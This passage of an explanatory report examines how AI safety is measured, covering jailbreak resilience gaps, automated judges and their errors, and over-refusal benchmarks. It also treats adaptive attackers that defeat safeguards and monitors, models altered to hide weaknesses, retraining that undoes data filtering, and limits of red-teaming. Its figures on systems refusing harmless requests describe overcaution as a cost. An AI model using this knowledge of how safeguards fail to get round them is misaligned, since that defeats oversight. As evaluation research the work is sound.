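resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported that 35 of 39 text systems received a lower safety grade under attack, and that the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on MLCommons' safety benchmark under standard use, and that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

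Three invented systems show how to read the gap.

| System | Safe answers per 100, plain | Safe answers per 100, under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| B | 98 | 60 | 38 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 2 |

A refusal benchmark would rate A and B equal, although B fails on 40 in 100 attacked requests and A on five. Ranking by the gap alone would put C first, because C already gives unsafe answers to 20 in 100 plain requests and the attacks add little to that. The rate under attack puts the three in a sensible order, but developers can't tell from it what to repair. B's safeguard acts but fails under attack, while C's often doesn't act even on plain requests. A report should therefore print the rates with and without attacks, along with the gap between them.

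All three figures together can still miss some failures. Suppose the attack got unsafe answers to ten requests that C had refused when they were asked plainly, but C refused eight others under attack that it had answered before. The gap would still be 2, but an attacker who could ask either way would get unsafe answers to 30 requests in a hundred. Testers can count these cases if they keep the paired records.

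### What the 2026 benchmark found

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark appeared in October 2026. Maple and colleagues chose ten popular open-weight chat models by recent download counts, taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. They lost two of the ten when a hosting service changed its catalogue, which left three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, and five larger ones.

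The team took its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Each attack was a single text message from someone who could see only the system's answer. The team implemented twelve attacks but analysed eleven, because the judge could not properly assess the other.

The team chose the 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, from a pool of about 12,000. It kept those that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve trial systems, then favoured the ones that most of those systems had handled safely. Two reviewers picked the final 24 for each hazard from the top 75. This is a reasonable way to test attacks, since an attack can't change the result for a request that every system already answers. But because the sample wasn't random, the unsafe rate on plain requests is a poor guide to how often these systems help with harmful requests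 in general.

An answer counted as unsafe if it gave actionable help or treated the harmful act as acceptable. For privacy and sexual content, only actionable help counted. The unsafe rate can therefore include answers that condone a crime without helping anyone commit it.

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 points. Few systems were close to that average. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the mean for the five larger ones was roughly zero. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave unsafe answers less often under attack than on plain requests.

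Size may not fully explain the difference. The team chose its attack settings by testing which worked best on three trial models, two of them small. One of the small models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight systems in the final test, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated its gap. They call the finding about smaller systems preliminary. They also warn against reading the fall from 19.81 points in the first release to 7.57 as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

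The results by hazard show how misleading the plain requests can be on their own.

| Hazard | Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
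| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

On plain requests, the systems were 13 times as likely to give an unsafe answer about sexual content as about violent crime. Under attack, the rates of unsafe answers for the two hazards were only one percentage point apart. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks had more refusals to undo in the hazards where the systems had refused most often. They add that a hazard with a high rate of unsafe answers on plain requests has less room to get worse, although a rate of 20% could still have risen much further.

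The rate of unsafe answers varied more by type of attack than by type of hazard. The two most effective attack categories produced unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time on average, while four others produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. An attacker who knew this would use the most effective category, so 35.7% is a better guide to the risk these systems face than the overall rate of 18.65%. The best single attack against a particular system may succeed even more often.

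### Why a gap can be negative

A negative gap can't describe worst-case robustness, even though it seems to describe a system that becomes safer when attacked. An attacker who gets more from plain requests will use those instead.

Let p₀ be the unsafe rate on plain requests and p₁ to pₖ the unsafe rates under k different attacks. The published gap uses an average, while a worst-case gap would use the maximum and include the plain request among the attacker's options:

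published gap = average(p₁, …, pₖ) − p₀

worst-case gap = max(p₀, p₁, …, pₖ) − p₀

The worst-case gap cannot fall below zero. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 12% of plain requests, and to 2%, 4% and 21% of requests under three attacks. The average under attack is 9%, so the published gap is −3 points. The worst-case gap is +9 points, because the attacker will choose the third attack.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the negative gaps, but their results cannot distinguish between them. A system may have misunderstood the altered request and answered harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. If so, a more capable successor could understand the request and comply. Or the system may have given an unsafe answer in a form that the judge could not read, in which case the system was less safe than its score indicated. The settings that control how a model picks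 its words may also have contributed.

The remaining possibility is that the system noticed the attack. This could be real robustness, if the system recognised the harmful request despite the disguise. But it could also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the message asks for. Such a system would refuse a harmless question in the same form, and might have no defence against an attack whose form it didn't recognise. Maple and colleagues expect more developers to train for this, and may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. They could do so by putting harmless requests into the form of each attack and counting how many the system refuses.

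### Errors by the judge and small samples

On 859 human-labelled answers, the automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark's results. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe answers in the benchmark itself, the overall unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, even for perfectly safe systems. The actual rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers there than in the labelled set.

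Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't necessarily cancel the error. Maple and colleagues found that answers to attacks are harder to judge than answers to plain requests. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers to plain requests and 12% of safe answers under attack, a system that never gave an unsafe answer would appear to have a gap of 7 points, almost as large as the reported average. The benchmark's overall gap may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

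The choice of judge can reverse a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open-weight models on 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways. One type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. It ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request, without refusing or providing any help.

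Nguyen and colleagues also tested how stable refusals are. When they asked Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, each of the 50 requests once, none of the three judges found an unsafe answer. They then asked each request 100 times in the same words. The phrase-matching judge found at least one unsafe answer to every request, and the language-model judge found at least one to half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent, and judging 100 answers per request creates more chances for a false alarm. But if the 50% figure is right, a 0.7% chance of an unsafe answer on each independent attempt would be enough to produce it. A refusal benchmark that asks each question once would probably miss a failure that rare, even though a user could find it by repeating a plain request.

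Small samples add further uncertainty. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use a fraction of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Such a test can distinguish two systems only if their rates differ considerably. The interval also covers only chance variation among similar requests, and real users may ask quite different ones.

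In the MLCommons benchmark, eight systems each answered the same 24 plain requests per hazard, for a total of 192 answers per hazard. The 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points, but four more unsafe answers to plain requests about suicide and self-harm would have erased the gap for that hazard. Because the systems shared the same 24 requests, the 192 answers are less informative than answers to 192 different requests would be. MLCommons withheld each system's results by hazard because it could not yet give reliable margins of error for them.

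### Counting the harmless requests a system refuses

The resilience gap doesn't reveal over-refusal either, since a system that refused everything would have a gap of zero. Testers also need harmless requests to detect it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a test that includes both harmless prompts that sound dangerous and similar prompts that are unsafe, so a system can't do well by reacting to alarming words.

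Tests for over-refusal have their own problems. Beyer and colleagues point out that the carefully written test sets are small, while some larger ones include ambiguous requests that a developer might reasonably want its model to refuse, so a model would score worse for following its developer's rules. They regard this as fairly easy to fix, because testing a harmless request takes only one answer and no search for an attack.

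*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, measures both risk and over-refusal. It pairs each of 500 adversarial requests on national security and public safety with a harmless request on a similar subject. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a famous robbery might be paired with a request for a history of the robbery. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial request to check whether an answer contains usable harmful detail. Three language models answer these questions by majority vote. The risk score is the average share of "yes" answers, and the over-refusal score is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

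Scale AI's *Fortress* page scores risk and refusals of harmless requests separately, but ranks models by risk alone. In the September 2025 ranking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 shared first place, with risk scores of 12.96 and 16.01. Claude refused 21.07% of the harmless requests and o3 only 7.42%, a large difference in usefulness that the ranks don't show. All three models on the judging panel, including o3, also appear in the ranking. MLCommons avoids this overlap by excluding its judges from the systems it tests.

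FORTRESS doesn't include its harmful requests without the attacks, so it can't measure a resilience gap. DeepSeek R1 had the worst risk score, 74.39, and rarely refused harmless requests. It may have had a safeguard that the attacks defeated, or hardly any safeguard. Finding out would require testing it on the same harmful requests without the attacks.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index merges the results of four public evaluations, including a version of FORTRESS, and the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques into one score. The score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals, so a system can't get the top score by refusing everything.

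A buyer can use the single number to compare dozens of models quickly, but can't tell from it separately whether a safeguard is present and how well it withstands attacks. If the refusal part of the score were a simple average of the refusal rates on plain and attacked requests, a system that refused 99% of plain requests and 61% of attacked ones would score 80%, and so would one that refused 81% and 79%. The first system needs a stronger safeguard, while the second needs one that acts more often. With different weights, other pairs of refusal rates would produce the same score.

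The index also tests closed models through the companies' own interfaces but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis wants to simulate what a motivated person could do, and someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. This fairly compares what such a person faces, but it doesn't show how an open-weight model would behave in a product that adds filters.

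Publishing separate results takes little extra work. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) ranks seven frontier models on one leaderboard for standard safety benchmarks and another for established jailbreak attacks. MLCommons gives each system a safety grade and a jailbreak-resistance grade, both relative to the same reference system, and shows the change between them. A low jailbreak-resistance grade is a warning, but a high one covers only the attacks in the set, and an attacker who changes approach after a refusal can try others.

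## Experiments with adaptive attackers and altered models

Fixed tests use attacks devised earlier, often against other systems. To find out how much these tests overstate a safeguard's robustness, researchers keep the safeguard the same and use a stronger attacker. In the opposite experiment, they alter a model without changing how it refuses plain requests and check whether it has become easier to attack. If refusals of plain requests were a good guide to robustness, systems that refused them about equally often would do about equally well in both kinds of experiment.

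### One safeguard at a time, against three kinds of attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, one at a time, on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023 whose own refusals are weak. They sent each version 100 harmful requests in three ways: plainly, with one known attack reused unchanged, and with prompts that an automated attacker had optimised against that safeguard. The optimisation used knowledge of how the safeguard worked. They ran it three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard.

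The guard model in this experiment is a separate language model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Two probes check the chat model's internal activity, at an early and a middle layer, for signs of a harmful request. Two filters check for statistically unusual text. Another safeguard is a standing instruction that primes the model to refuse, and another sends the model several altered copies of each request and follows the majority of the answers.

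| Safeguard | Harmful help, plain requests | One known attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Instruction to refuse | 3% | 13% | 75% |
| Early-layer probe | 3% | 32% | 75% |
| Filter for odd characters and words | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | 3% | 29% | 73% |
| Filter for improbable text | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 5% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% |

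With the instruction to refuse in place, 3% of plain requests got harmful help, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 75% of the time. It succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard (95% confidence interval 69% to 79%). Its success rates against five of the six safeguards other than the guard model fell inside that interval, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them from having no safeguard. Majority voting lowered the rate somewhat, and the guard model lowered it to 3%.

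Vicuna on its own gave harmful help with only 7 of the 100 plain requests, so an improvement to 3% is a difference of just four requests. How often a safeguard intervened is a more informative measure. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests but none of the 300 optimised ones. An auditor who sent only plain requests would have had good reason to record the probe as present and working, and would have seen no sign that it had failed against this attacker.

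The filter for improbable text could mislead an auditor who relied on a fixed test. It blocked none of the plain requests and stopped the known attack every time, but the adaptive attacker got past it 72% of the time. In a paired test with only the known attack, it would have had a resilience gap of −7 points and tied with the guard model under attack.

The 3% success rate against the guard model also depended on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with another automated attacker, which worked differently and tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. It did far worse than the original attacker against the other six safeguards, as one would expect with fewer prompts, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time. The two attackers mostly succeeded on different requests, so someone who used both would have succeeded in 64 of 300 attempts, or 21%. The guard model's robustness,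 averaged over the requests, would therefore be about 0.97 if tested with only the original attacker and about 0.79 if tested with both.

These results come from small, old models tested with one message at a time, so they can't be used to predict how a current commercial system would do. The automated judge probably made the attacks look slightly weaker than they were. Success rates rose by up to six points when the researchers replaced its labels with a human reader's on the responses that the reader had checked. The effect of majority voting depended on the model. On identical prompts, voting cut harmful answers from 76% to 54% for Vicuna, but for the more cautious Llama 2 7B the rate was 15% without voting and 17% with it.

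### Adding safeguards together

Developers combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven together, 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to confirm from this experiment. The other six together let 57% of attacks through, while the best of them alone let through 65%. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

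Estimates based on separate tests of each safeguard were lower than the attacker's actual success rate against combined safeguards, for every combination with enough data to tell. On 47% of the attempts, all six safeguards had failed when attacked individually, but the attacker succeeded 57% of the time against the six together.

The safeguards often failed on the same requests, mostly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Two independent runs of the attack on the unprotected model agreed on which requests succeeded about as closely as the safeguards did, so the overlap is little evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

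Using all seven safeguards also made the chatbot much less useful. Vicuna left 8 of 100 harmless requests unanswered on its own, 26 with the guard model, and 83 with all seven safeguards. These requests were deliberate counterparts to the harmful ones, so the chatbot would probably refuse everyday questions less often. Still, going from the guard model to the full set added 57 refusals per hundred harmless requests and reduced harm by only about one percentage point.

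Safeguards can overlap even when no attacker is optimising against them. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors, including text classifiers and probes, on 647 harmful requests to Google's Gemma 4 31B. Each monitor caught requests the model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests the model answered. A monitor adds protection only when the model would have answered, so its overall detection rate overstates its value. On 344 requests that the model did not reliably refuse, the best single monitor missed 153, while all seven combined missed 184 at the same false-alarm rate.

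### Attackers that learn from each reply

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by adapting to a system's replies. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does a job, such as drafting support replies or assessing a supplier, while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. An automatic check determines whether the model broke a rule of the task, for instance by revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender began each attempt with no memory of the others.

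| Attempts counted | Claude Opus 4.6 gave way | GPT-5.4 gave way | Gemini 2.5 Pro gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three models look almost perfectly safe if only the first attempt counts, but attackers had won 11.4% of all contests by the fifteenth, and the rate was still rising. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher rates after 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

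Part of this pattern arises because the team revised the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several attempts. The near-zero starting point is therefore a poor guide to first attempts in general. A control experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence that adapting helps. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that could see neither won none of 36, although both had 15 attempts. Repeating a fixed test 15 times would thus have missed most of what the adaptive attacker could do.

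Memory also helped the defender. When the defender could remember earlier attempts and the attacker's instructions stayed the same, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17. A real attacker can often get around this memory by starting a new conversation for each attempt, unless the company tracks attempts across an account.

Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar averages but different weaknesses. In repeat tests with 60 contests per model, Opus revealed a protected password in 30, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In a scenario about whether to accept a conference paper, Gemini gave in in 26 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. The average over 21 scenarios therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the task.

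Even the ranking of the models depended on what counted as a success. Under a broader check that searched the whole output for protected text, the rate for Opus rose from 7.9% to 15.2% and the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 9.5% to 10.8%, so Opus now had the higher rate. The broader check also counts cases where the model only repeated something the attacker had supplied, so neither check is clearly the right one.

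Using several attacking models uncovered more failures. Against Gemini, the most productive one found 24 distinct successful inputs, while all three together found 53 in three times as many contests. An audit that uses only one attacking model will miss attacks which that model doesn't generate or refuses to attempt.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them unchanged as a fixed test. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they were found against, but in only 12% against the other two models. Transfer between models was uneven, and attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. Saved attacks are thus a reasonable way to check whether a developer has fixed known failures, but they can make a different model look more robust than it is.

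Changing the safeguard had equally uneven effects. When the team added a paragraph of defensive instructions to the models' prompts, successful attacks across six scenarios fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. In two scenarios they fell from 13 and 10 of 45 to none, so testing only those two would have suggested that the problem was solved. In the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45.

In a competition on the same benchmark, 20 teams built software defences around one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The attackers' success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defence, so an auditor can't infer a product's robustness from the name of the model it uses.

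The scenarios simulate tasks without real tools, and most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five contests. The overall rise in attack success with more attempts is well supported, but finding no successful attacks on a particular model in one scenario is weak evidence that the model would resist more attempts.

### Training against one kind of attack

A developer who learns of a successful attack can train the model to resist it. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, presented at ICML 2026, reports an experiment that trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The attack success rate fell to safe levels within three rounds. But models trained to resist only one family of attacks still failed against other families at double-digit rates.

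The obvious remedy is to train against several attack families at once, but over-refusal was a problem. The result depended on how many harmless requests the researchers mixed into the training data. No mixture they tried produced a model that refused plain harmful requests, answered harmless ones and resisted attacks across families. An audit that measured only two of these properties could easily miss this, since audits using two of the three possible pairs would have passed models that were not robust.

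The paper proposes that model cards list the families of attack that a developer has hardened and certified a model against. Auditors could then concentrate on families missing from the list. Attackers could do the same, but a defence that depends on attackers not knowing which families are missing would fail Kerckhoffs's requirement.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

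### Equal refusals, unequal robustness

Most of these experiments vary the attacker, but Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) varied the model in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They altered three small open-weight models so that each still refused as before but was easier to push into giving harmful answers. They compared each altered model with its original, using tests that only observed the models and tests that interfered with their internal workings.

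| Original → altered model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Harmful answers under a directed internal disturbance | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Steps of harmful training before the model complied 80% of the time | 10 → 5 | 17 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

On plain requests, the altered models were at least as safe as their originals, and a classifier that read the models' internal activity without disturbing it couldn't distinguish the two. The altered models were less safe when the researchers applied a small disturbance aimed at producing harmful answers. Random disturbances of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 12% of prompts, so the altered models were not simply unstable. They also began giving harmful answers sooner than the originals when the researchers trained them on harmful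 material.

Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that observational tests certify and the vulnerability that only an intervention reveals. An auditor can't calculate the audit gap from the resilience gap, because both rates in that measure come from observing answers to prompts.

The altered models matched their originals less closely on known jailbreaks. The altered Llama gave harmful answers to 5 of 15 jailbreak prompts and the original to none, while the altered Gemma did slightly better than its original. Jiang and colleagues attribute these differences to chance, which is reasonable with so few prompts, but the difference for Llama may have been real. When they ran an automated search for jailbreaks on 25 other requests, it succeeded 52% of the time against the altered Llama and 16% against the original. A larger fixed test might have exposed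 this weakness. The result also suggests that the text of a prompt can sometimes exploit such a weakness, though Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompting alone is enough.

This experiment refutes the idea that equal refusals guarantee equal robustness by providing three counterexamples. It can't show how often models that refuse equally differ in robustness in practice, because the researchers made these models to demonstrate such a difference. The models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters. The main tests also need access to a model's internals, which an attacker has after downloading an open-weight model but not when using a company's chat interface.

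The team ran the same tests on four released, safety-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. None showed a large weakness of this kind. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the clearest sign of one, complying with 16 of 60 prompts under a directed disturbance and 8 under a random one. Refusals and robustness may well correlate more closely in ordinary models than in the altered ones, but an auditor would have to test robustness to find out.

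### Models that never learned the dangerous material

A model can also resist attack without refusing anything, if its developer kept the dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on data from which the team had removed text about dual-use biology. The filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The team did not train these models to follow instructions, so the models had no trained refusals to test.

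The researchers tested the models' knowledge of biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored at about chance level on the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as the safeguards the team had added to other models after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject unchanged, but it quickly undid the added safeguards. This matters for open-weight models because many people retrain them for innocent reasons.

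The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the dangerous information they needed. The researchers point out that the added danger is limited, because a person who can find such a passage could also read it without a model's help. One of the added safeguards made models worse at using supplied passages, so combining it with filtering covered more kinds of attack. None of the defences or combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

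Later studies have mostly confirmed that filtering resists retraining better than other safeguards do, but they disagree about how much protection that provides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that costs and filtering errors make it difficult at scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, presents filtering as the safer option while robust post-training safeguards are lacking. The paper predicts that restoring the material would be fairly efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an adversary.

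Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins, and the loss was greater in larger models, while performance on other proteins stayed largely intact. But further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model.

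Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also be cheap, at under $100, if the attacker had a suitable dataset and knew how to use it. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' measurements. Ten thousand training steps is far more than the few hundred that undo most other safeguards, but someone who can rent a powerful chip for a day could run them. The filtering is robust against someone who can only question the model, but Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not a robust safeguard by itself against someone with the model's weights, the missing data and some skill.

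The attacker's choice of training settings can also affect how durable a safeguard appears. *DETER* (2026), which tests another way of suppressing knowledge during training, cites evidence that stronger attack set-ups can substantially reduce the durability reported in earlier studies. It therefore tunes the attacker's settings before measuring how much retraining a model withstands. Otherwise, a safeguard could appear durable only because the attack was badly configured.

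Filtering may protect larger models better. In the protein experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters needed at least 30 times as much computing to recover as one with 150 million. But those experiments measured performance on viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the removed data. Restricting the data looks promising because the protein models needed examples from a virus family to become good at predicting that family, and did not readily learn this from other families.

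## Red-teaming by people and what a failed attack proves

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI, where few people knew of it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. Developers now cite red-teaming as evidence that their safeguards are robust, often on the grounds that the testers found nothing serious.

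### Who the testers are

A developer's own staff usually know the system best. They can test it before launch and retest it whenever an engineer changes a filter. But they have a conflict of interest, because a serious finding would delay their employer's launch.

Contractors bring outside skills, but the developer pays them. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". An honest tester can provide such findings, but a firm that hopes for repeat business has some reason to avoid those its client wouldn't want to cite.

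Government institutes have no such commercial interest and can get very deep access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers safeguard prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the private reasoning of its monitoring models, and it switched off account bans. The arrangement was voluntary, so an institute that wants to be invited back has to stay on good terms with the company.

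In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to report flaws, usually for a reward. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. The company learns which attempts worked but not how many failed, so a lack of reports may only mean that few people tried.

Open contests record the failures too. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Some programmes fall between these forms, such as Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

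| Form | Access and time | Skill | Incentive | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Deepest access, before and after launch | Knows the system well | Salary, with pressure to launch | The company decides |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract allows, often for a few weeks | Specialist | Fee and repeat business | Usually needs the client's consent |
| Government institute | Sometimes near in-house access, for weeks or months | Specialist, including national security | Public duty and continued access | Often publishes results but withholds methods |
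| Bug bounty | The public product, with no fixed end | Varies widely | Reward or credit | Set by the programme |
| Open contest | The contest site, for days or weeks | Varies widely | Prizes | Often only after the prizes |

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

One verified successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but a red team that finds none has shown only that its testers did not succeed with the skill, access and time they had.

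In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with a different kind of attack, which succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If the team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported no exploitable flaw.

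Large contests show how often one tester fails to break a model that others can break. In a Gray Swan contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models whose names they couldn't see. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179 of them broke any model, yet together the participants broke all 24 models in the ranking. An auditor who picked one participant at random would have had about a 74% chance of getting a clean report. Many participants may have barely tried, and professionals should do better, but a reader can't tell from a line such as "external testers found no jailbreak" which sort of tester the company hired.

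How much a failed attack proves depends as much on what the testers were looking for as on their skill. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The model launched on 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and by 12 June the US government had learned of a narrower bypass, found by Amazon researchers, that led it to impose export controls. The testers' result was still correct, because the bypass was not universal. Anthropic also found that weaker models could do everything the bypass had unlocked. Anyone who had read "no universal jailbreak" as "no jailbreak", however, was proved wrong within three days. Anthropic had not encouraged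 that reading, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* predicts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Claimed successes need checking as well. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it by prompting alone. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers, that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs at all, and that the rest contained only general public information. If Anthropic is right, the researcher showed at most that one layer can fail. But Anthropic is a party to the dispute, so an independent auditor would want to see the logs.

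Even verified successes differ in seriousness. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. The lowest level, zero, applies whenever the attacker gains nothing new. A jailbreak that helped find a famous software flaw before anyone knew of it would therefore rate as serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. Because a finding's severity can fall to zero while the safeguard stays just as weak, an auditor should record severity separately from the fact that the safeguard failed.

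UK AISI's special access gave it information that real attackers lack and accounts that no one could ban. OpenAI reports that, by the end of the exercise, developing a universal attack triggered so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing. A successful attack under those conditions doesn't prove that an ordinary user could repeat it, but a failed one is better evidence of robustness than a failure by someone with a free account.

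### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that a clean run leaves open at the 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

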